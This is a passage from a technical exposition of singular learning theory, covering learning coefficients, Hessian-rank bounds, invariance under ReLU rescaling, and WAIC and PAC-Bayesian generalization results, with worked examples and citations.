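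The exponent k_j describes how slowly the loss rises as u_j moves away from zero. A larger k_j flattens the loss near zero, which increases the low-loss volume and lowers the ratio. The exponent q_j describes how strongly the change of coordinates compresses volume near u_j = 0. With a larger q_j, an interval of u_j near zero represents less of the original parameter space, which raises the ratio. If k_j = 0, the loss does not depend on u_j and the coordinate gives no pole.

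Most losses are not products of powers. In 1964 Hironaka proved resolution of singularities, which implies that any analytic K can be written as such a product in new coordinates, up to a factor that is never zero. The change of coordinates consists of repeated blow-ups, which are substitutions such as x = u, y = uv. This substitution replaces the origin with a line of values of v, one for each direction of approach, and contributes a factor u to the volume element. Several overlapping coordinate patches are usually necessary, and λ is the smallest ratio found in any of them. It does not depend on the choice of resolution, and it is rational because every ratio is between whole numbers.

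For a whole parameter space, λ is the smallest local coefficient among its global minima. Volume shrinks more slowly when the exponent is smaller, so the most degenerate minima eventually account for most of it. Likewise, the coefficient at w* is never larger than the coefficients at equally good minima arbitrarily close to it, since every ball around w* contains some of them.

### Four worked exponents

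The table applies the rule to four two-parameter losses at the origin. The volumes for x²y⁴ and x²y² are areas within the unit square, 0 ≤ x, y ≤ 1.

| K | Substitution | K after it | Volume element | λ | m | V(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | x = u, y = uv | u²(1 + v²) | u du dv | (1+1)/2 = 1 | 1 | πε |
| x² + y⁴ | x = u²v, y = u | u⁴(1 + v²) | u² du dv | (2+1)/4 = ¾ | 1 | about 3.50 ε^(3/4) |
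| x²y⁴ | none | x²y⁴ | dx dy | min(½, ¼) = ¼ | 1 | 2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2) |
| x²y² | none | x²y² | dx dy | min(½, ½) = ½ | 2 | √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)) |

In one patch, the first blow-up of x² + y⁴ gives K = u²(v² + u²), which is still not a product of powers. A second blow-up resolves it, and composing the two gives the substitution in the table. No other patch gives a smaller ratio.

The Hessian at the origin is the zero matrix for both x²y⁴ and x²y², but their learning coefficients are ¼ and ½ respectively, so no quantity computed only from the Hessian at that point can distinguish them.

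For K = x²y², the condition K ≤ ε means xy ≤ √ε. The strip with x ≤ √ε has area √ε. To its right, the region lies below the curve y = √ε/x and has area √ε log(1/√ε). Adding the two areas gives the formula in the table, which equals 0.330 at ε = 0.01 and 0.056 at ε = 0.0001. The apparent exponent between these tolerances is log(0.330/0.056)/log(100), or about 0.385, well below the true value of 0.5.

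The discrepancy disappears very slowly as ε shrinks. On a log-log plot, the slope of V at tolerance ε is ½ − 1/(2 + log(1/ε)), which reaches 0.49 only when ε is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The area for x²y⁴ also departs from a pure power law, but by a relative amount of ½ε^(1/4), which is 5% at ε = 0.0001 and 0.5% at 10⁻⁸. Convergence is much slower when m > 1 because the correction shrinks logarithmically in ε rather than as a power of ε.

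### λ as an effective dimension

Since λ = d/2 at a non-degenerate minimum, 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters. If the loss is a sum K₁(x) + K₂(y) in separate variables, exp(−nK) is a product and its integral factors. The logarithms add, so λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m = m₁ + m₂ − 1. Each quadratic direction therefore contributes ½, each independent direction of order 2k contributes 1/(2k), and a direction that does not affect the loss contributes 0. An appendix to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses this count to interpret measurements in a k-dimensional slice of a language model's weight space. The coefficient would be k/2 if the loss on the slice were regular, k/4 if quartic in every direction, and near 0 if flat.

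Contributions do not add when directions interact. If the loss is a product K₁(x)K₂(y), the zeta function factors, and λ is the smaller of λ₁ and λ₂. If the two are equal, their multiplicities add. For example, x² and y² each have coefficient ½. Their sum x² + y² has coefficient 1, while their product x²y² has coefficient ½ and a logarithmic factor in the volume.

The quantity 2λ can differ from the number of parameters minus the number of directions in which one can move without increasing the loss. At the origin of x²y², there are two parameters and two such directions, one along each axis, but 2λ is 1 rather than 0 because moving along both axes at once raises the loss. 2λ can also be a non-integer, such as 1.5 for x² + y⁴.

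### Bounds from the Hessian rank and the set of minima

Two simpler quantities confine λ to a range. Let r be the rank of the population Hessian at w*, and let d′ be the dimension of the set of equally good minima near w*. Then

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ (d − d′)/2.

Muta and Imaizumi (2026) rigorously prove the lower bound in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*. With the origin at w* and the eigenvectors of H as axes, u denotes the r coordinates with positive curvature and v denotes the d − r coordinates with zero curvature.

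Fix v near zero and vary u. The loss curves upward in every u direction, so it has exactly one lowest point nearby, at some u = σ(v). Now measure u from that point. The terms of first order in u vanish, and Taylor's theorem gives

K = uᵀB(u, v)u + Res(v),

where B is a positive definite matrix near the origin and Res(v) is the loss remaining at the lowest point for that v. Taking B^(1/2)u as the new u gives

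K = ‖u‖² + Res(v).

This is the splitting lemma. The residual Res is nonnegative because K is. The gradient and Hessian of Res are zero at the origin, so it can grow there only at higher than second order.

If K ≤ ε, then ‖u‖² ≤ ε, so u lies in an r-dimensional ball whose volume is proportional to ε^(r/2), while v stays within a bounded region. Close to w*, the change of coordinates multiplies volumes by factors between two positive constants. Therefore V(ε) is at most a constant times ε^(r/2), so λ is at least r/2. Muta and Imaizumi use the zeta function for this last step.

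The upper bound holds because every neighbourhood of w* contains a smooth d′-dimensional piece of the set of minima. Both K and its gradient vanish on that piece, so near it K is at most a constant C times the squared distance from it. Every parameter within √(ε/C) of the piece therefore has K ≤ ε. These parameters form a tube with volume proportional to ε^((d−d′)/2), so V(ε) cannot shrink faster than that. As *Math for AI safety* notes, λ is therefore below d/2 whenever the set of minima has positive dimension.

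| K at the origin | r/2 | λ | (d − d′)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x² + y⁴ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
| x²y⁴ | 0 | ¼ | ½ |
| x²y² | 0 | ½ | ½ |

The bounds coincide when r = d − d′, that is, when the loss has positive curvature in every direction leading away from the set of minima. This is the smooth valley with quadratic walls, where using a pseudo-determinant corrects the Laplace approximation. Here Res is zero for every v near the origin, so λ = r/2 and m = 1, and the learning coefficient contains no more information than the rank of the Hessian.

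The splitting lemma also implies the converse. By the rule for sums, λ equals r/2 plus the learning coefficient of Res, and that coefficient is zero only if Res is zero throughout a neighbourhood of the origin. Any excess of λ over r/2 therefore comes from growth above second order, which the Hessian at w* does not measure.

The bounds can differ even when the minima form a smooth manifold. For K = w⁴, the only minimum is a point, which is a smooth manifold of dimension 0, but λ is ¼ while (d − d′)/2 is ½. This is a counterexample to Zwiernik's Lemma 2.8, which states that λ = (d − d′)/2 whenever the minima form a smooth manifold. The lemma's proof assumes that the loss is a sum of d − d′ squares in suitable coordinates, which amounts to assuming that r = d − d′.

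Muta and Imaizumi compare λ with the rank in reduced-rank regression, where the model is y = UVx for matrices U and V. Their example has 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs, which gives 26 parameters. The true map has rank 1, so one hidden unit is redundant. They calculate λ at three minima where the model matches the true map exactly.

| Weights of the redundant unit | Hessian rank r | 2λ |
|---|---|---|
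| Input weights zero, output weights not all zero | 14 | 14 |
| Output weights zero, input weights not all zero | 21 | 21 |
| All zero | 12 | 14 |

The local coefficient thus depends on the parameter, not just on the function it computes. The table also shows that the two measures order minima differently. The minimum with all of the redundant unit's weights at zero is the simplest by Hessian rank, but it has the same λ as the minimum in the first row. Every neighbourhood of it contains minima of that kind, which determine how fast its low-loss volume shrinks.

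The second example is a linear network with layers of 5, 3, 2 and 1 units and a true map of zero. At the minimum where only the output matrix is zero, the paper reports λ = ½, but its formula gives 1. A value of ½ would also violate the rank inequality, because the Hessian there has rank 2.

Muta and Imaizumi also suggest using 2λ to decide which small Hessian eigenvalues to treat as zero, because in practice the eigenvalues decay gradually and the exact rank is hard to determine. They tested this with sampling estimates of λ. In networks with the GELU activation, which is analytic, twice the estimate roughly bounded the number of large eigenvalues. The results were unclear for ReLU, which is not analytic and so falls outside the theorem. They also use the rank inequality to bound covering numbers, a standard measure of the size of a class of functions.

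### Exact values and upper bounds for small models

Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a resolution exists, but finding one is usually very hard, so researchers know λ exactly only for certain families of models. One of Zwiernik's formulas covers trees of binary variables in which only the outermost variables are observed. In the smallest case, one hidden variable influences three observed ones, and the model has 7 parameters. The coefficient is 7/2 if all three observed variables are correlated, 5/2 if only two are, and 2 if all three are independent.

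For two parameters, one can often read λ from the Newton polygon of K. This region is the convex hull of the points (a, b) for each term x^a y^b of K, together with everything above and to the right of those points. If the diagonal first meets the region at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ, provided that the coordinates satisfy a normalization condition. For x² + y⁴, the diagonal meets the segment from (2, 0) to (0, 4) at (4/3, 4/3), so λ = ¾.

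The condition on the coordinates is necessary. For (x − y)², the diagram gives λ = 1, but the correct value is ½ because the loss has one quadratic direction and one free direction. Using x − y as a coordinate gives the correct value. Earlier procedures for finding suitable coordinates did not always terminate. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) present what they believe is the first deterministic algorithm that gives the exact coefficient for every polynomial in two variables.

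They applied it to networks with power-function activations that reuse the same weights in successive layers, and found that λ can fall as layers are added. A linear chain that reuses a single weight w shows how. With L layers it computes w^L x, so if the true output is zero, K is proportional to w^(2L) and λ = 1/(2L). Each extra layer lowers λ by making the loss flatter near w = 0.

For larger networks, the learning coefficient λ can usually only be bounded from above. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) bounds 2λ for networks with one hidden layer and an analytic activation, at minima where some hidden units are redundant. The paper expresses this bound as a shopping problem.

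A network with one input, one output and H hidden units computes Σ a_i tanh(b_i x). When the true output is zero, one minimum is the point where all the weights are zero. The power series of tanh contains only odd powers, so the network's output is zero only if Σ a_i b_i, Σ a_i b_i³, Σ a_i b_i⁵ and so on are all zero. To bound 2λ at this minimum, we add the powers of b in these conditions, 1 + 3 + 5 + ..., until the total reaches the number of redundant input weights, which here is H. The bound is the number of conditions used, and if only part of the last power is needed to reach H, that condition counts as the corresponding fraction.

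With H = 100, the budget covers exactly ten conditions, since 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100, so the bound on λ is 5. For networks with one input, Kurumadani's formula agrees with the exact coefficients already known. The network has 200 parameters, so BIC would use 100 in place of λ. The Hessian at this minimum is zero and the set of minima has dimension 100, so the general inequality gives only 0 ≤ λ ≤ 50.

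In this example λ grows roughly as √H/2, while the parameter count grows as 2H. For wide networks with p inputs, *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) derives an upper bound on λ that grows as H^(p/(p+1)), also slower than the parameter count. The difference in growth rates shrinks as p increases, because the exponent approaches 1.

With more than one input, Kurumadani's bound can exceed the true coefficient. An example is a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, where the true map is zero. At the minimum where all weights are zero, the shopping rule gives λ ≤ 2. The exact value is 3/2, which equals the general upper bound (d − d′)/2, where d = 8 is the dimension of the parameter space and d′ = 5 is the dimension of the set of pairs of 2 × 2 matrices whose product is zero.

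The agreement follows from a result of Lehalleur and Rimányi, cited in *From Global to Local* (2025), that λ always equals half the codimension d − d′ of the set of minima in deep linear networks. The paper concludes that these networks do not capture all the degeneracy possible in other models. In the tanh network, for example, λ is 5, but half the codimension is 50.

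## What changes under rescaling and what does not

Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised this objection to flatness in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. The objection applies to most curvature measures and even to low-loss volume, but not to the learning coefficient.

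### Rescaling a ReLU network

A ReLU unit turns its input z into max(0, z), so multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the output by α. If we multiply every first-layer weight by α and divide every second-layer weight by α in a network with one hidden layer, the two changes cancel, and the training and test losses stay the same.

Rescaling changes the Hessian. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of weights in the first and second layers. Around the new point, rescaling stretches the loss surface by a factor of α along the n₁ first-layer axes and compresses it by the same factor along the n₂ second-layer axes. If H is the old Hessian, the new one is DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix with n₁ entries equal to 1/α and n₂ equal to α. Its determinant is α^(2(n₂−n₁)) times that of H.

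Dinh and colleagues discuss the Hessian's top eigenvalue and trace. If the Hessian is not zero, rescaling by a suitable α makes both exceed any chosen number. In a deeper network whose Hessian has rank r, rescaling can make at least r − n_min eigenvalues exceed any chosen number at once, where n_min is the number of weights in the smallest layer. Any minimum that generalizes well therefore has an equivalent that is sharper, by these measures, than a given minimum that generalizes badly.

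The smallest example is the earlier two-weight network with a ReLU added, so that it computes w₂ max(0, w₁x). The excess loss is again ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² when the inputs are positive with mean square 1, the true slope is 1, and w₁ is positive. Its minima lie along the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1.

| Quantity | At (1, 1) | At (3, 1/3) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope computed by the network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
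| Top eigenvalue and trace, w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 9.1 | 100 |
| Determinant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Determinant after adding 0.01 to each eigenvalue | 0.020 | 0.091 | 1.0 |
| Learning coefficient λ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The determinant is zero everywhere on the hyperbola because the loss is constant along it. It is also zero at any minimum of a ReLU network where neither layer is zero, since rescaling traces a curve of parameters with the same loss. The factor α^(2(n₂−n₁)) then multiplies zero and has no effect, so in practice the objection matters for the trace, the top eigenvalue and damped determinants.

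Using volume directly does not avoid the problem. Dinh and colleagues prove that the connected low-loss region around such a minimum has infinite volume for every ε, so all such minima are equally flat by this measure. In the example, the region lies between two hyperbolas, and its area from w₁ = 1 to w₁ = A is 2√(2ε) log A, which grows without bound as A increases.

Measuring V(ε) inside a ball keeps it finite but makes its value depend on where the ball is. A small ball at (10, 0.1) contains about a seventh as much low-loss area as one of the same radius at (1, 1), because the valley is narrower at (10, 0.1). Both areas are proportional to √ε, so λ is ½ at both points.

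### Why the exponent does not change

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) distinguish symmetries from reparametrizations in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*. A symmetry, such as the rescaling above, moves the weights to another point in the same space. A reparametrization describes the same network in new coordinates, as polar coordinates do for points in a plane. Lau and colleagues give a single proof, in an appendix, that neither changes λ.

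Suppose that w = g(u), where g is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Its Jacobian matrix J, the matrix of first derivatives, then has a continuous determinant that is never zero. On a closed ball around the minimum, 1/|det J| therefore stays between two positive constants c₁ and c₂. The low-loss volume in the new coordinates is

Ṽ(ε) = ∫ 1/|det J| dw,

with the integral taken over the region where K ≤ ε. It follows that

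c₁V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂V(ε).

The logarithms of the two volumes differ by at most a constant, while log ε goes to minus infinity, so dividing either logarithm by log ε gives the same limit, λ. The multiplicity m is also unchanged, since a different m would make the ratio of the volumes grow without limit or shrink to zero as a power of −log ε. Although g does not send balls to balls, the image of a ball contains a smaller ball and lies inside a larger one. All sufficiently small balls give the same λ, so the image does too.

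The proof obtains this invariance by discarding every bounded factor, including the determinant in the volume formula for a non-degenerate minimum. Lau and colleagues note that the volume V(ε) itself is not invariant at any fixed tolerance ε.

The discarded factor can be large. For a non-degenerate minimum with a million parameters, doubling the basin's width in every direction adds a million bits to the log volume and leaves λ at 500,000. Raising ε by a factor of four also adds a million bits. The effect of width becomes negligible only over a range of tolerances much wider than a factor of four.

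Invariance is also weak evidence that λ is the right measure, because cruder quantities are invariant too. Examples are the number of parameters and the rank of the Hessian, since multiplying a matrix on both sides by invertible matrices cannot change its rank. Muta and Imaizumi contrast λ, which they say can be viewed as "a new notion of flatness", with measures based on Hessian eigenvalues, which reparametrization can change. But reparametrization cannot change the rank, which they bound by 2λ and which equals 2λ in a smooth valley with quadratic walls.

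### The evidence and the determinant

The objection applies to the determinant on its own, but not to the Bayesian evidence from which it came. Near the minimum of a regular model, the Laplace approximation to the evidence is proportional to

φ(w*)/√det H,

where φ is the prior density. In the coordinates u, the density becomes φ(w*)|det J|, because a probability density must compensate for the stretching of space. The Hessian becomes JᵀHJ, so √det H is also multiplied by |det J|, and the two factors cancel. With w = 10u, for instance, a curvature of 4 becomes 400 and its square root rises from 2 to 20, but the prior density also rises tenfold.

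Smith and Le answered Dinh and colleagues by arguing that their own formula divides each curvature by the precision of the prior, and that anyone who rescales the parameters must rescale this precision too, or the model itself changes. They add in a footnote that some reparametrizations still alter the approximate evidence. One reason is that their formula expands around the peak of the posterior density, and a non-linear change of coordinates moves this peak. In a regular model, this discrepancy shrinks as n grows.

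Kristiadi and colleagues show what can happen when the formula is recomputed without transforming everything. They trained a network and then rewrote it with weight normalization, which stores the length and direction of a weight vector separately. The log evidence changed from −212.7 to −227.1, although the fit term stayed at −143.4. Weight normalization also adds parameters, which they name as one cause of the difference, so this is not a pure test of a coordinate change.

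Smith and Le's reply covers changes of coordinates, whereas the rescaling argument compares two points of one model under one prior. The evidence around those two points can differ. But both points give the same function, so the evidence for that function is the integral over the whole valley. In the two-weight example, this integral does not depend on the curvature at either point.

Integrating across the valley at (w₁, w₂) gives √(2π/n)/√(w₁² + w₂²). A small change dw₁ moves the point a distance of √(w₁² + w₂²) dw₁/w₁ along the hyperbola. Multiplying the two gives

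√(2π/n) dw₁/w₁.

The same proportional change in w₁ covers a longer stretch of the valley where it is narrow. Ignoring the prior, each tenfold increase in w₁ therefore contributes the same volume, however steep the walls are. When the layers differ in size, rescaling also multiplies volumes by α^(n₁−n₂), so the contributions vary along the valley, but they still add up to a single number for the function.

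### A change of variable that alters λ

The invariance proof requires both g and its inverse to be smooth. The substitution w = u³ is smooth and one-to-one, but its derivative 3u² is zero at u = 0, so 1/|det J| is unbounded near u = 0.

The loss K = w², with w between −1 and 1, becomes K = u⁶ under the substitution w = u³. The length of the interval where K ≤ ε changes from 2ε^(1/2) in w to 2ε^(1/6) in u. At ε = 10⁻⁶, these lengths are 0.002 and 0.2. The learning coefficient λ is 1/2 if the prior is flat in w and 1/6 if it is flat in u.

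Carrying the prior over gives a different result. A flat prior on w has density ½, which becomes (3/2)u² in the new variable. The prior probability of the low-loss region is then

∫ (3/2)u² du = ε^(1/2),

with u running from −ε^(1/6) to ε^(1/6), so λ is still ½. In the ratio rule (q + 1)/(2k), the prior raises q from 0 to 2 while k = 3, and the ratio changes from 1/6 to 3/6. One can normally leave the prior out of the calculation of λ because it is positive and bounded near the minimum, but here it vanishes at exactly the point that matters.

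Dinh and colleagues illustrate their general argument with maps of the form

u = (|w − ŵ|² + b)^a (w − ŵ),

with b ≥ 0 and a > −½, which flatten or sharpen a one-dimensional loss near ŵ. When b is positive, the map and its inverse are both smooth, so the curvature changes and λ does not. Setting b = 0 and a = −1/3 gives the cube root of w − ŵ, which is the substitution above with the minimum at ŵ. The same family thus contains maps that change only the constant in the volume law and maps that change its exponent.

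In practice, researchers don't transform the prior to match when they change architecture. A three-layer linear chain that reuses one weight u computes u³x, and an ordinary Gaussian prior on u is positive at zero. When the true slope is zero, the learning coefficient λ is therefore 1/6 for this chain and 1/2 for a single layer, although both compute the same function. So λ depends on the architecture and the prior as well as on the function.

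Lau and colleagues make the same point with a model that has one parameter between 0 and 1 and computes

w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₂ is the truth, the loss near w = 0 grows as w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16. If f₁ is the truth, the minimum at w = 1 is quadratic and λ is ½. The simpler function has the larger coefficient.

They concede to a critic, Joar Skalse, that a preference for low λ cannot by itself explain why neural networks favour simple functions. It only means that a model favours whatever it can easily represent. They conjecture that λ depends less on the model in real networks, where weights act more like source code than like tuning constants, but they offer no proof.

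### Invariant measures of flatness

Researchers who favour curvature have responded by changing how they measure it. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define adaptive sharpness as the largest increase in loss over perturbations whose size is measured relative to each weight. In its simplest form, the perturbations δ satisfy

Σ (δ_i/w_i)² ≤ ρ².

At (1, 1) this region is a disc of radius ρ, and at (3, 1/3) it is an ellipse with semi-axes 3ρ and ρ/3. The ellipse is stretched exactly as the loss contours are, so the largest increase in loss over the region is the same at both points. Kwon and colleagues proved this for every rescaling of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged. They also found that this increase has a rank correlation of 0.64 with the generalization gap, compared with 0.17 for ordinary sharpness.

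The corresponding Hessian measure, which Cheng and colleagues use, multiplies each entry H_ij by |w_i w_j|. In the two-weight example, this gives a matrix of ones at every point on the hyperbola, with eigenvalues 0 and 2. Relative flatness instead multiplies the curvature within each layer by the squared norm of that layer's weights. Rescaling divides one factor by α² and multiplies the other by α², so their product doesn't change. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is an early proposal for an invariant measure.

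Adding a constant to each weight's scale can break the invariance. In the sharpness measure that Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues used in 2016, the width of the box for each weight was proportional to |w_i| + 1. Because of the added 1, shrinking the first layer enough brings the point where that layer is zero into the box. The output is constant at that point, so the measured sharpness becomes high. Kwon and colleagues also add a small constant to each weight's scale for numerical stability, so their measure is nearly invariant for weights much larger than that constant, but not for weights smaller than it. Cheng and colleagues warn that scale invariance does not imply invariance under more general changes that preserve the function.

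Kristiadi and colleagues offer a more general repair for changes of coordinates. A metric G is a positive definite matrix at each point that defines lengths and angles there. They replace H with

E = G⁻¹H.

In new coordinates, G and H become JᵀGJ and JᵀHJ, so E becomes J⁻¹EJ, which has the same eigenvalues as E and hence the same trace and determinant. This holds for any metric, including the Euclidean one, as long as one transforms the metric along with H.

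This does not answer the rescaling objection by itself, and Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetries to future work. With the Euclidean metric, (1, 1) and (3, 1/3) still have top eigenvalues of 2 and 9.1, because they are different points in the same coordinates. A metric that varies from point to point can remove this difference. If G is diagonal with entries 1/w_i², then E has the same eigenvalues as the adaptive Hessian, so Cheng and colleagues' measure is a special case of Kristiadi and colleagues' construction.

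But someone still has to choose G, and this is equivalent to choosing a prior, because using √det G as the unnormalized prior density φ turns φ/√det H into 1/√det E. The natural candidate is the Fisher information matrix, because the model determines it. However, if the model contains the true distribution, the Fisher matrix equals H at a non-degenerate minimum, so E is the identity matrix and det E is 1 at every such minimum. At degenerate minima the Fisher matrix has no inverse, so practitioners add damping, which again requires a choice.

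Another option is to treat all weights that give the same predictions on a data set as a single point, as *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) does. The resulting space is called a quotient space.

These repairs make λ's invariance less of an advantage than its proponents suggest. λ still needs no metric, and the same proof of invariance covers all smooth symmetries and coordinate changes. Apart from rescaling, λ also distinguishes x²y⁴ from x²y² at the origin, where both Hessians are zero and E is therefore zero for every G. But with a suitable G, E can distinguish two non-degenerate minima with different curvatures, which λ never can.

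### Testing the estimate under rescaling

These results concern the exact coefficient λ. In practice, researchers estimate λ by sampling parameters near w*. The usual sampler adds noise of the same size in every direction of the given coordinates, and it keeps the samples close to w* with a Gaussian penalty, (γ/2)‖w − w*‖², which also treats all directions equally.

The noise makes the sampler slow after a rescaling. With α = 10, curvature falls by a factor of 100 in one layer and rises by the same factor in the other. The step size has to be small enough for the steepest direction, so the sampler needs far more steps to explore the flattest one.

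The restraint causes an error that more steps cannot remove, because it changes the distribution from which the sampler draws. The estimate is the average of N times the excess loss, where N is an effective sample size. For a quadratic direction with curvature h, the variance of the samples is 1/(Nh + γ), so that direction contributes

½ · Nh/(Nh + γ).

If Nh = 100 and γ = 1, a curved direction contributes 0.495 to the estimate, close to the correct ½. If a rescaling divides h by 100, the contribution drops to 0.25. The estimate is approximately invariant only while γ is much smaller than Nh in every curved direction.

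Lau and colleagues tested the estimate on small ReLU networks by rescaling two adjacent layers by a factor α that ranged over eight orders of magnitude. It stayed constant up to statistical error. To make the test feasible, they added a preconditioner, a matrix that gives each direction its own step size, and set its entries by hand from the known value of α. They acknowledge that practical applications would have to learn this matrix during sampling, and that they did not test invariance in general.

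The printed update rule applies the preconditioner to the gradient but not to the noise. A sampler that followed this rule would divide each quadratic direction's contribution by the matching entry of the preconditioner, and the estimate would vary enormously with α. The reported stability suggests that the code scaled the noise too. Even with scaled noise, preconditioning only speeds up the sampling and leaves the restraint in place. The test therefore shows that an estimate can be stable when the experimenter supplies the rescaling in advance, which is weaker than the invariance the theorem gives for λ.

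## Generalization theorems and PAC-Bayesian bounds

Invariance under rescaling makes λ well defined, and Watanabe's theory separately relates λ to Bayesian prediction on new data. With n training examples, the expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n. The theoretical case for flatness rests largely on PAC-Bayesian bounds, which limit the average population loss over a distribution of parameters around the trained one. The free energy F_n underlies both results.

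### The excess loss of Bayesian prediction

A Bayesian learner does not choose one parameter. It averages the predictions of all parameters, weighted by the posterior. Write p(x|w) for the probability of an observation x under parameter w, and E_w for the posterior average given n examples. The learner's probability for a new observation is

p*(x) = E_w[p(x|w)].

Its Bayes generalization error is the expected value of −log p*(x) on new data, minus L(w*), the lowest population loss in the model.

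This error is the amount by which the free energy grows when one more example arrives. The evidence Z_n integrates the prior times the probability of n examples, and Z_{n+1} has one extra factor, p(X_{n+1}|w). The ratio Z_{n+1}/Z_n is therefore the posterior average of that factor, and

F_{n+1} − F_n = −log p*(X_{n+1}).

The right-hand side is the loss on an example that the learner has not yet seen. Averaging over data sets and inserting F_n ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ log n gives

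expected loss ≈ L(w*) + λ log(n + 1) − λ log n ≈ L(w*) + λ/n.

A model with d = 10 parameters and λ = 2 has an expected excess loss of about 0.002 after 1,000 examples. A regular model with 10 parameters has λ = 5 and an expected excess loss of about 0.005.

Subtracting the two asymptotic formulas does not quite prove the result, because a bounded remainder can still change by more than 1/n from one sample size to the next. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, instead uses leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training example from the posterior given the other n − 1. He proves that the cross-validation error and the generalization error add up to 2λ/n, up to terms smaller than 1/n. The two errors have the same expected value to this order, so each averages λ/n.

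The sum of the generalization and cross-validation errors is nearly constant, even though both vary from one training set to another. With λ = 2 and n = 1,000 the sum is 0.004, so a training set with a cross-validation error of 0.001 has a generalization error of about 0.003. Training on an unusual sample improves the model's fit to that sample and worsens its predictions for others. Nobody can use this relation to correct a cross-validation score, because calculating the cross-validation error requires subtracting the loss of w* on the same examples, and w* is unknown.

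The theorem requires an analytic model on a bounded parameter space. It also requires that, near the minima, the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio between w* and w is at most a constant times the ratio's mean. This second condition holds if the model contains the true distribution or is regular near the minima, but it can fail otherwise. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for networks trained on real data.

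The more serious limitation is that λ/n describes predictions averaged over the posterior, but practitioners normally use one trained network. The λ/n theorem gives no guarantee for a single network at the bottom of a basin. Watanabe considers posteriors in which the log-likelihood is multiplied by an inverse temperature β. Ordinary Bayesian learning has β = 1, and maximum likelihood corresponds formally to β = ∞. In regular models the leading term of the generalization error is the same for every β, but in singular models it depends strongly on β. He adds that maximum likelihood in singular models often diverges or generalizes very badly.

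### WAIC and the singular fluctuation

Estimating the generalization error does not require λ. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) needs only the training data and samples from the posterior:

WAIC = training loss of p* + V(n)/n.

Here V(n) is the sum over training examples of the posterior variance of log p(X_i|w), whereas elsewhere V denotes low-loss volume. A large V(n) means that parameters with substantial posterior weight assign very different probabilities to the same training examples.

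The variance is the right correction because it is the difference between two averages that one can expand in the same way. Removing example i from the posterior divides the weight of each w by p(X_i|w), so the left-out prediction for X_i is 1/E_w[1/p(X_i|w)]. Let ℓ be log p(X_i|w), with posterior mean μ, variance v and third cumulant κ, a measure of skewness. For this example,

cross-validation loss = log E_w[e^(−ℓ)] ≈ −μ + v/2 − κ/6,

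training loss = −log E_w[e^ℓ] ≈ −μ − v/2 − κ/6.

The skewness terms cancel, so the difference is v. The first omitted term is of fourth order, and Watanabe shows that such terms average to order 1/n². WAIC and cross-validation therefore agree closely on each data set, not just on average, in both regular and singular models.

Watanabe's singular fluctuation ν is half the limit of the expected value of V(n). Since WAIC equals the generalization loss on average, the expected training error of p*, relative to the loss of w* on the same examples, is

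λ/n − 2ν/n = (λ − 2ν)/n.

The gap between test and training loss is then 2ν/n. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, λ and ν both equal d/2 and the gap is d/n, which is the correction in Akaike's information criterion.

Two models of n numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 illustrate how the coefficients behave. Both models fix the variance at 1. The first has mean w and excess loss w²/2, and the second has mean w² and excess loss w⁴/2. With a prior that is constant near w = 0, λ is ½ for the first and ¼ for the second. Numerical integration gives ν ≈ 0.17 for the second.

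| Expected value, in units of 1/n | Mean w | Mean w² |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss of averaged predictions, λ | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Excess loss of one posterior sample, λ + ν | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Training error of averaged predictions, λ − 2ν | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Gap between test and training loss, 2ν | 1.00 | 0.35 |

A single parameter drawn from the posterior has a larger excess loss than the averaged prediction. In the regular model, it is twice as large. So even a training method that sampled perfectly from the posterior would not achieve an excess loss of λ/n with one network.

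λ and ν can also change independently. Suppose the numbers in the first model really have variance 4, while the model still assumes 1. The excess loss is still w²/2, so λ remains ½, and for a flat prior the expected generalization error is ½ log((n + 1)/n) with either variance. But ν rises from ½ to 2, and the gap between test and training loss quadruples to 4/n.

According to Watanabe's theory, ν determines the generalization gap for Bayesian predictions, and λ determines how far the test loss is from the best achievable. Low-loss volume determines λ but not ν. This matters for interpreting studies of flatness, which often compare a curvature measure with the generalization gap. If two networks both reach zero training loss, they rank the same by gap as by test loss, but otherwise the rankings can differ.

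### PAC-Bayesian flatness bounds

PAC-Bayesian (probably approximately correct) bounds apply to any distribution Q over parameters, not only the Bayesian posterior. Q can depend on the training data as long as the prior P does not. The complexity term in these bounds is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of log(q/φ) under Q, where q and φ are the densities of Q and P. The divergence is large when Q concentrates on a region with little prior probability.

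For a loss between 0 and 1 and any t > 0 fixed in advance, one standard bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all Q at once:

E_Q[L] ≤ E_Q[L_n] + (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/t + t/(8n).

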